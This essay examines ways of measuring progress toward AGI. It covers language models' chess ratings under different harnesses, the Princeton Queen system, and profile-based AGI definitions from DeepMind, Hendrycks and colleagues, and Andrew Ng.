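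The nearer forecasts may already be too cautious. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can do at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the expected gain had come in less than three weeks. Underestimating progress on coding doesn't show that 2050 is wrong for every office job, but it is some reason to doubt that date.

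## Since 2020: Language models at chess

The proposal to treat a strong chess rating as a sign of AGI is too vague to bet on because it doesn't specify which models qualify, which rating scale applies, what rating the model must reach, whom it plays or what help it may have. A testable version would require a general-purpose language model, with no special training in chess, to reach 2,000 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, in rated games against people. Its harness could show it the position and previous moves and reject illegal moves, but could not contain a chess engine or any advice on how to play. A player rated 2,000 is a strong amateur who would beat almost anyone who knows the rules but would usually lose to a master.

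The closest published versions are bets. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* is on whether a model will win a single game, by the end of 2028, against a grandmaster with a classical rating of at least 2,700. Its creator explained in 2023 that the aim was to find out whether a generally intelligent system could play chess without having been built for it, and added that people are not chess-playing machines either.

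The model and the grandmaster exchange moves in standard notation, as in blindfold chess, and the model doesn't see a board. The model can write any amount while it thinks, and can run many copies of itself to compare moves or search ahead. It can't use an engine or a database of games. In December 2025 the creator also ruled out any engine that the model writes for itself. A second Manifold question with the same title, *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, has looser format rules, but it requires that the model can do more than play chess and bans even a calculator.

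One win is a weaker requirement than a rating. A model rated 2,400 has an expected score of about 0.15 per game against an opponent rated 2,700, which it could reach by winning 10 games in 100 and drawing another 10. At that win rate, it would have about a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten games. The bet could also fail even if the model is strong enough. One commenter suggested that Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, played ChatGPT blindfold only because nobody could imagine him losing, and that he would be less likely to agree to play blindfold if he expected a close match.

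The price on *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* fell from 67% in January 2025 to 48% in March 2026, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* shows 42% in June. Traders may have become less impressed with the models, but the models also had less time left before the deadline, and the market's creator had ruled out the easy method of writing a chess engine.

### Learning chess from game records

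Chess suits language models because players record their games as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". A program that predicts what comes next in such a record is also choosing a move. The writer Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory* lists two early articles on the subject from 2020, Alexander's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* and Cheng's *Transformers Play Chess*. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all language models.

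In 2023 people noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continued text instead of holding a conversation, played chess surprisingly well. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher matched it against the engine Stockfish at various strengths and estimated its rating at about 1,750, although it made an illegal move in 16% of games. GPT-4 was better at nearly everything else but less reliable at chess. Later that year OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all from players rated at least 1,800.

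A model that almost nobody considered generally intelligent had already come within 250 points of the 2,000 threshold, and a more general model did worse. If chess strength closely followed general ability, the more general model should have played better. The amount and format of chess in the training data, and how OpenAI later adapted each model for conversation, probably mattered more than general ability.

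### Losing to a random opponent

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, tested over 50 models with a harness that did not require them to remember anything. On its turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It did not see the earlier moves. Each model first played 30 games against a very weak opponent that chose legal moves at random.

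Most models still could not beat it consistently. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Often the main problem was following the harness's instructions rather than playing chess. The harness recorded a loss for any model that failed three times in a row to give a valid instruction or took ten turns without moving, which ended 71.9% of non-reasoning models' games. Qwen2.5-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never failed in this way, but it drew 29 of its 30 games and lost the other because it could not checkmate an opponent that made no attempt to defend itself.

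OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at medium reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues then had some of the best models play an adjustable engine, Dragon 1. At low effort, o3 earned a rating of 758 on a scale based on chess.com games, which they describe as only slightly above the average player. Results varied a lot with the wording and format of the conversation, so they partly reflect how well each model worked with this particular harness.

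Other chess tests in 2025 gave similar results. In ChessArena, no model could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human players rated around 1,100. In August, Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament for eight general models. The models had no list of legal moves and lost a game after four illegal attempts at a move. In the final, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. The Spectator's *LLM chess* suggested that chess could become a standardised test for chatbots, like the SAT for students. A knockout tournament shows which model is better on the day, but it doesn't give the models ratings comparable to a human's.

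For a more direct comparison, a Manifold user with a FIDE rating of about 1,900 plays one rapid game against most new general models and bets on the result in *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* The user plays white, shows the model the current position and the game record on every turn, and bans all tools. A model loses if it makes three illegal moves.

Between late 2025 and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Meta's Muse Spark each lost a chess game to the same user. Muse Spark repeatedly tried to recapture a piece illegally, even after the user explained that it could not. One loss is weak evidence of a model's strength, but if the models had been as good as the user and no games were drawn, the chance of six losses in a row would be about 1 in 64. In April 2026, bettors put the chance of a win by any model announced before 2027 at 21%, and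 by any model announced before 2028 at 46%.

### Positions nobody has seen

Whole games begin with openings that models can recall from millions of game records. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids this by using 100 positions from artificial games. The first six moves of each game are random, then Stockfish plays at limited strength until the game ends. Epoch AI keeps a position if it has one best move that the weakened Stockfish missed, unless that move just takes an undefended piece.

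The model receives the position as a line of text and has to find the best move. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players each tried 20 puzzles.

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2,400 | 75% |
| 2,265 | 50% |
| 2,035 | 75% |
| 2,000 (online rating) | 40% |
| 1,700 | 47% |

The player rated 2,035 did as well on the puzzles as the one rated 2,400, and better than the one rated 2,265. Luck could explain this because there were so few puzzles, but the result still means that nobody can safely convert a puzzle score into a rating. The puzzles also test only the ability to find a single strong move, whereas a real game requires avoiding serious mistakes for 40 moves or more.

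Scores on even this simple test depended on its harness. An audit found that several versions of Claude often used up their allowance of text without submitting a move, which the benchmark counted as a wrong answer. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, which shows models how much of the allowance is left and prompts them for an immediate move when it runs out. The new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable. Epoch AI considers chess to have little broader significance and uses the puzzles mainly as a cheap test of planning and spatial reasoning.

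### How Queen works

In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton University reported a much higher rating in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their system, Queen, writes an analysis of a chess position and recommends a move. They estimated its rating at 2,697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on the same scale.

Queen joins a chess network to a language model. The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. It has 240 million parameters, takes the 64 squares of the board as input and plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. The language model is SmolLM3, a small general model with 3 billion parameters and little or no special training in chess. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the two with about 470 million new parameters, which let SmolLM3 use Leela's internal representation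 of the position at every step as it generates text. Leela never gives SmolLM3 a move, but it developed this representation while learning to choose good moves, so the representation already contains much of the chess judgement.

The language model first had to learn to read this picture. Bhaskar and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could check. An easy question was, for example, which pieces stand on a particular file (a column of the board), and a hard one was which captures are possible after several more moves. The trained system correctly answered 99.97% of the easiest type of question and 96.07% of the hardest.

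Next, they trained it on 8,402 sample analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, after discarding those that recommended illegal or bad moves. At this point, the system had a rating of 1,782. It then went through seven rounds of training on improved versions of its own analyses:

1. The system suggests three moves for a position and analyses the position that results from each.
2. If a suggested reply is a mistake, the process starts again from the position where the mistake occurred.
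3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the old one, and the system trains on the new explanation only if the line is better.

Stockfish also supplied a good move whenever all three suggestions were poor. The rating rose to 2,539 after four rounds, fell to 2,434 after the fifth and reached 2,697 after the seventh. Queen uses neither Stockfish nor any separate search program during a game.

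Another version began without Sol's examples, using explanations that a program had generated from templates. It started higher, at 2,115, and reached 2,497 after three rounds. The main version gained more over the same rounds, from 1,782 to 2,346, but still finished lower. So Queen's playing strength does not seem to depend on Sol's examples.

### Queen against the general models

Bhaskar and colleagues had each system play 32 games, four against each of eight engines, and used the results to estimate its rating on the scale for fast (blitz) games on the chess website Lichess. The paper also gives the median ratings of titled players on Lichess. The figure for the Leela network alone comes from an account of the paper, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

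| System or group | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |
| C1-4B | 514 (lost all 32 games) |

The three general models, Gemini, Sol and Luna, used high reasoning effort. They received the current and earlier positions as text, with no list of legal moves. Queen leads Gemini by 496 points and Sol by 626, so it should score about 95% against Gemini and about 97% against Sol.

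The paper emphasises that Queen beat these models with roughly a thousandth of their parameters. That is impressive engineering, but it tells us little about which system is more general, because Queen received the position through a network that had already learned to play chess extremely well, while the other models had to work from text alone. Novaknown makes the same objection and notes that the Leela network alone is 290 points stronger than Queen.

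Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether Queen was copying Leela's choices and adding an explanation afterwards, using 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. Queen chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and something else in 14.7%. Queen therefore isn't an exact copy, but disagreeing with Leela in these positions makes almost no difference to the quality of play. A better test would use positions with only one good move, where a player without its own judgement would have to rely on Leela.

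Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. Sol, as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's and 3.61 for its own. Sol may favour its own style of analysis, but it also scored Queen slightly below Luna, which plays far worse. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen may invent a tactical theme in one round and then train on that error in the next. We expect a human grandmaster to give good reasons for good moves, and that expectation is part of why we consider strong players intelligent.

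### Which system scored 514?

Novaknown mistakenly reports that Queen's language model scores 514 without the engine network, and concludes that removing the network lowers the score by 2,183 points. The 514 in the table is the score of C1-4B, a separate chess model of similar size that Bhaskar and colleagues included for comparison. Tang and colleagues had built C1-4B earlier by training a language model on expert chess reasoning.

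The researchers also tested Queen without Leela, but only an early version, the one rated 1,782. They replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, and the rating fell to 514, the same as C1-4B's. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, this version found an acceptable first move 9.7% of the time, down from 73.9% with Leela. C1-4B managed 43.2% on the same puzzles, so the two systems are clearly different despite their equal ratings. Testing the finished Queen this way would have meant repeating seven expensive rounds of training without Leela, and the paper gives no figure for that test.

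The rating of 514 is probably a floor produced by the method of calculation, and it barely measures playing strength. When a player loses every game, a lower rating always fits the results better, so the Elo formula has no best estimate. A third system, which kept Leela but skipped the training on board questions, also received exactly 514. A player rated 1,000 would almost certainly lose all 32 games against these opponents too, with an expected score of about 0.03 points.

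The third system had access to Leela's representation of the board but could not use it, and it found an acceptable move in only 1.3% of the puzzles. So Novaknown is right that Queen depends heavily on the engine network, but the language model also had to learn a good deal before it could use the network.

### How accurate is 2,697?

Bhaskar and colleagues give no margin of error, but Kolasani and colleagues describe a standard way to calculate one:

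standard error = 400 / (ln 10 × √(sum of E × (1 − E) over all games))

E is the player's expected score in each game. For evenly matched players, E is 0.5 and each game adds 0.25 to the sum. After 32 such games the sum is 8, the standard error is about 61 points, and the 95% interval is about 120 points either way. This assumes that no games are drawn. Draws would narrow the interval somewhat.

Queen's opponents had ratings from 1,978 to 2,865, and several were much weaker than Queen. Games against much weaker opponents tell us less about a player's rating, because the stronger player is expected to win. With Queen's actual opponents, the formula gives an interval of about 160 points either way, or roughly 2,535 to 2,860. That range includes the median ratings of both grandmasters and international masters. Queen's lead over Gemini is far too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's 130-point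 lead over Sol could easily be.

Narrowing the interval to 50 points either way would take about 190 evenly matched games. Bhaskar and colleagues found that games with Sol often cost more than $15 each, so rating one model this precisely would cost nearly $3,000. Some comparisons use far fewer games. *LLMs and path autonomy*, a blog post that recommends chess for testing planning in isolation, matched GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 over two games. By the same formula, two games leave an uncertainty of about 480 points either way.

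### Different scales and different opponents

Lichess ratings usually run higher than FIDE ratings. A player must reach a FIDE rating of 2,500 to become a grandmaster, and many grandmasters later fall below that, yet the median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2,730. Queen's rating of 2,697 therefore suggests the strength of an ordinary grandmaster at most. The Manifold question is about opponents rated 2,700 by FIDE, who are among the few dozen best players in the world.

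Informal estimates can add further error. *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600* bases its estimate on games against numbered levels of Stockfish, and rates level 6 at about 1,650 and level 7 at about 1,950. If those ratings are off by 100 points, the estimate for ChatGPT is off by the same amount.

The choice of opponents can matter even more than the scale. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned chess from positions evaluated by Stockfish. Without searching ahead, it reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people but only about 2,300 against other programs. DeepMind suggested that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

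All of Queen's rated games were against programs. Four of the eight opponents were networks running on Leela's software, and Bhaskar and colleagues used the known strength of Leela networks to set the rating scale. Queen might do better or worse against people. Human opponents can look for a weakness and keep exploiting it, as ordinary players did with OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

DeepMind's transformer also shows that a high chess rating is weak evidence of generality. It belongs to the same broad family of networks as ChatGPT, and its rating against people was higher than the median grandmaster's. But it can only evaluate chess moves, and can't explain them or play draughts. Any evidence of generality therefore has to come from the criterion's conditions, such as excluding models with special chess training.

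Gemini 3.1 Pro is more relevant to the criterion than Queen, because Google sells it as a general model and it played without a chess engine. Its estimated Lichess rating was 2,201, give or take about 175 points, and would be lower on FIDE's scale. It may still be near the level of a strong amateur. That would be a large improvement on o3's 758 in 2025, even allowing for the different websites and harnesses. Few people called Gemini 3.1 Pro an AGI, and anyone who thinks it isn't one has less reason to be impressed when the next model reaches a similar rating. Google has not said how much chess was in Gemini's training, so we don't know whether this strength came from general reasoning or from training on many games.

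### The same rating in five harnesses

Suppose a general language model reaches 2,000 on FIDE's scale in five harnesses. The model has done different work in each one to reach the same rating.

| The harness supplies | The model has to | What the rating mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the moves so far | Track the position, follow the rules and choose a move | Memory for the position and chess judgement |
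| Also a list of legal moves | Track the position and choose from the list | Nearly the same, but without knowledge of the rules |
| Also a board display and notes | Choose a move | Chess judgement, as in a human's rating |
| A computer on which to write a program | Design and test a chess engine | Programming |
| A finished chess engine | Copy out the engine's move | The engine |

The first case is harder than ordinary human chess because the model has to play blindfold, which even strong players find difficult. Reaching a rating of 2,000 this way would be good evidence that the model can keep track of a changing situation over many steps. It would still be weak evidence of generality if the model had practised on millions of games, as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1,750 suggests.

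A list of legal moves helps a model less than it may seem to. The random player in *LLM Chess* also chose from the legal moves and played very badly, so a model that reaches a rating of 2,000 with a list must have found the good moves itself. But the list can hide a failure to understand the position. Muse Spark's illegal recapture showed that it had lost track of the board. With a list, it might have chosen a bad legal move instead, and no one would have noticed the reason. Tests would be better if they let models attempt illegal moves and reported how often they did so.

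Showing the board puts the model in roughly the same position as a tournament player. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, describes a harness that gives models memory and structure and enforces legal moves, and argues that language models are terrible at chess mostly because people prompt them badly. If so, low ratings in the first two cases are partly due to poor presentation. The notes are harder to judge, since tournament players can't use notes during a game. Notes that the model writes itself are a substitute for memory, but if a person fills them with advice on openings and endgames, that person deserves some of the credit for the rating, as did the people who set the values in Deep Blue's evaluation function.

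In the fourth case the rating could be far above 2,000, because even a simple engine can examine many thousands of positions a second. The rating's value as evidence of generality depends on how much the model worked out for itself. Shannon published the basic design in 1950, and complete chess engines are available online, so a model could reproduce one largely from memory. That would still be useful programming, but not good evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar problem.

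In the fifth case, playing strength has practically no upper limit. Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3,653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's best. A model that passes on Stockfish's moves shows that it can copy text, not that it can play chess.

Queen falls between the third case and the fifth. It chooses its own moves, but a chess engine's network supplies much more than a picture of the board. A commenter on the Manifold question asked whether a chess program built into the layers of a language model would count, and Queen comes close to that. The rules allow any help that is "already in the weights of the model", so Queen might qualify on a literal reading. It does not qualify if the rules are read in light of the creator's purpose, which was to test models that nobody had built for chess.

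### Does the model have to play well itself?

It may seem unfair to make the model play without an engine it wrote itself. Many excellent programmers are poor chess players, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. If a model can write an engine that beats every grandmaster, its own weak play might matter no more than a programmer's. A person who had a computer and needed to win a chess game by any method would be sensible to write or download an engine.

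This is a good argument against using weak play to show that a model is not an AGI, but it doesn't show that the two ways of reaching the rating are equally good evidence. People value a chess rating as evidence because it may reflect judgement, planning and the ability to learn from experience. When a model writes an engine to play for it, the rating measures how well the engine searches and how fast the computer is. Once the engine works, it will probably exceed 2,000 easily, and another 500 points would add almost no evidence about the model.

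The Manifold rules allow a thousand copies of the model to search through possible moves, but not a short program that does the same. Although both are forms of calculation, the distinction is sensible because the copies have to evaluate every position themselves, while using a program only requires the model to specify once how positions should be evaluated.

Writing a good program is arguably a more general skill than playing chess, and it deserves its own test. Testers could invent a board game that has no published engines or records of play. They could give models and human programmers the rules, a computer and the same fixed amount of time to write a program that plays it. The programs would then play each other. In a second round, the models and the people would play the game themselves after a few dozen practice games. A model could do well in the first round and badly in the second,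 so separate results would be more informative than one chess rating that mixes both abilities.

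## Since 2023: Definitions that turn AGI into a score

A chess rating doesn't measure abilities that chess doesn't require. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to replace single tests with profiles, which score many abilities separately. Someone then has to decide which abilities to include and how much each counts.

### A grid of performance and generality

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed classifying AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well.

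| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
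| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, such as people who are literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. A language model with a FIDE rating of 2,000 might therefore count as Expert at chess, but it would need similar results on most other cognitive tasks to be an Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, and they place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher.

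They classified the language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI. These models could write short essays and simple programs at the Competent level, but were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. The latest revision of the paper, from September 2025, renames level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", and still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites this revision when he argues that AGI has not arrived. The revision is weak evidence about newer models because it keeps the old examples and still dates its assessment to September 2023.

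A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or set the required share. They expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%. If so, a system that reached the 50th percentile on 60 of 100 listed tasks would not qualify, even though 60 is most of them in the ordinary sense.

The comparison with skilled adults can also make the standard higher than it looks. An average accountant is at the 50th percentile of accountants, but may be unable to write software or translate Polish. If the list included many specialised tasks like these, no single person would count as Competent.

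Whoever chooses the tasks also decides how much each ability counts, even without meaning to. If the list had 30 writing tasks and one memory task, a system with no memory could still pass nearly all of it. Morris and colleagues left the list open because they thought many organisations and disciplines should help to choose it. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers could keep adding tasks to. Once a system had passed enough tasks, including new ones, any undiscovered failures would probably be too unusual to matter in practice.

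### Ten abilities, ten points each

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues drew up a specific list of abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. One of them, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, had earlier summarised the theory as 16 broad human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and used the rest to define ten abilities for machines. Each is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

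| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, which requires a system to learn something and retain it for later use, such as the name of a person introduced the day before or the ending of a draft novel. Hendrycks and colleagues call this failure amnesia, since the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. In retrieval, both models could quickly produce ideas and words from what they had learned in training, but they got none of the four points for accuracy because they often made things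 up.

The ten abilities have equal weights, but the skills within them have very unequal ones. Planning, one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, counts for 1 point out of 100, while transcribing speech counts for 4. Few people are likely to consider transcription four times as important to general intelligence as planning.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, so a system with full marks for cognition and none for sensing and moving would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They acknowledge that many other weightings are possible and say they chose equal weights to emphasise breadth.

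Aguilera Briones separates the theory from the decisions that came after it. The theory is older than the dispute about AGI, so its authors could not have shaped it to suit a particular model. Nobody can drop memory from the list after seeing a low score without openly revising the definition. But the people who wrote the AGI definition, not psychologists, decided how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight them and who may certify a pass.

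Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also uses the 2025 scores. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would improve on 57%, especially in memory, but doubts that it would reach 100%. He also doubts that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities may be hard to test. Stronger models have come out since he wrote, so 57% is best read as a measurement of one model in 2025.

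### Equal totals, different profiles

*From Checklists to Clusters* questions whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent, however well it does at everything else. The total score allows for such a system because it is an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

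geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Here are four invented systems. Each has the same score for all nine abilities other than memory storage.

| System | Nine other abilities | Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| D | 100% | 10% | 91% | 79% |

Systems A and B have the same arithmetic mean, but only A could learn a job over several weeks. B's geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero. But the geometric mean is too high for System C, which scores 63% despite remembering almost as little as B.

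Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and 0% for memory storage, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the formula instead. He argues that an average lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another, while in people and complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole.

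With the geometric mean, Fourati reports that GPT-5's score falls to 16%, from a total of 58% in an earlier version of the definition. The true geometric mean is zero, because one of the scores being averaged is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing that zero with one millionth of full marks. The result depends mostly on the size of this replacement, which has nothing to do with GPT-5. One hundredth would have given about 39%, and a millionth of a millionth about 4%.

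Fourati prefers to average the results of a range of formulas, from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He supports this measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But a score on these puzzles and a score for progress towards AGI measure different things. If they were comparable, Claude Opus 5's later score on the same puzzles would have put it about 90% of the way to AGI.

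The zero also depends on how finely the list divides the abilities. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's 0 points for storage and 4 for retrieval would have become a single score of 20%. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine abilities would have been 61% instead of 57%, and its geometric mean 54% instead of zero. Later versions of the theory do separate storage from retrieval, so the division is not arbitrary. Still, a score that can rise from zero to 54% when two abilities are merged would make a poor threshold for AGI.

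### A profile without a total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, do not calculate a total at all. The paper is also from Google DeepMind, and Morris and Shane Legg helped to write both this and the 2023 paper. It lists eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
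- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list of ten. These two combine several of the others.

Testers would first give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and have an independent auditor. A large group of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This group should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. If the system beats 700 people out of 1,000 on the attention tasks, it is at the 70th percentile for attention.

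Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten faculties into a total, so the faculties need no weights. But they treat each one as necessary, since falling behind people in even one would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They still have to combine the results of different tasks within each faculty. They suggest either adding the results or using a statistical model to estimate the ability behind the answers, so some weighting remains within faculties.

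In their account, a system that scores below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fit this description too. If the ten scores were independent, only about 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, so the real share would be much larger, but it would reach half only if the same half of people were above the median on every faculty. A system that beats the median on all ten would therefore be more evenly capable than a typical person, and one that falls slightly short on a single faculty might still be as general as most people.

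Nobody can draw up these profiles properly yet because many of the tests do not exist. The paper by Burnell and colleagues shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems. It found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. In a post with the same title as the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle contest to build the missing tests. DeepMind is also working with academics on private tests.

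### Tests made for people

Like the IQ tests that a short program could pass, a memory test may measure something different in a machine. When a psychologist reads out a short list of words and asks a person to repeat it, the person has to rely on working memory because they can no longer hear the list. A language model still has the list in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, although Hendrycks and colleagues elsewhere blame GPT-4's imprecise working memory for its trouble with long documents. They explain that GPT-5's improvement appears in its reading score instead. That is a reasonable way to score the models, but it means that a memory test as short as those given to people could not detect the difference it was supposed to measure.

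Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that it defines tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. A system that answers their sample questions has not necessarily mastered the task, and evaluators should reword questions or use new ones to catch models that have trained on the test. Anyone may grade a system, and readers can judge whether the grading is reasonable. This approach keeps the definition usable as tests change, but two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

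Morris and colleagues were more cautious about human tests. They accepted that an AGI benchmark might include some, but only after researchers had checked that the tests were suitable for machines. Burnell and colleagues would give new tests to people and machines under the same conditions. This makes the comparison of scores fair, but the two groups may have used different abilities to get them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this as one source of uncertainty, along with badly written tasks and models that answer the same question differently each time they are asked.

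They also point out that reading is easier for language models, which receive text directly and don't have to recognise letters on a page. As a minimum, they expect an AGI to understand a text as well as a person who reads it. Speed is a different problem, because a machine's response time depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but do not count it as a faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10 points, of which GPT-5 got 3. Without speed, GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%.

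### When a tool supplies the missing ability

A model that cannot store memories may still keep a very long conversation in its input or search a database of old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing ability. A long input takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view will not be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Searching a database can correct a model's factual errors but does not replace learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues do suggest that an added module that keeps adjusting the model could count as long-term memory.

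Part of this objection is a prediction that testers could check. If a system with a notebook retained its user's corrections for several weeks and applied them without a reminder, it would have done what the memory tests require. Morris and colleagues hold that definitions of AGI should concern what a system can do, not the process behind it, so the notebook should count if it works. They still left open whether benchmarks should allow tools, because the right answer may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

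Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Results for the model alone would also not represent the product that people use. But they admit that testing the whole system would make the same model seem more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A tool can also change what a test measures. For example, a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

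Their minimum requirement is to give people the same tools, which matters a great deal for percentiles. A model with a calculator would beat nearly anyone multiplying six-digit numbers in their head, but would have no advantage over people who also had calculators. A reader of Todd's essay raised a similar objection to any definition relative to human ability, because a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and much more again with mathematical software. The reader is right that "human level" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the tools and the time allowed, but this does not rule out human comparisons that specify both.

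### A few days at an unfamiliar job

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, returned to a single test, but with no fixed content. In his Turing-AGI Test, a machine or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work for them, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback from the judge throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

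Neither the machine nor the human knows the job in advance. Ng thinks this is essential because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. His test also avoids some of the problems with profiles. It needs no weights for separate abilities, and the human comparison comes from someone doing the same work with the same tools. A system that forgot its training overnight would probably fail, but it would pass if it kept good notes and did the job well. The judge would not need to decide whether the notes were really memory.

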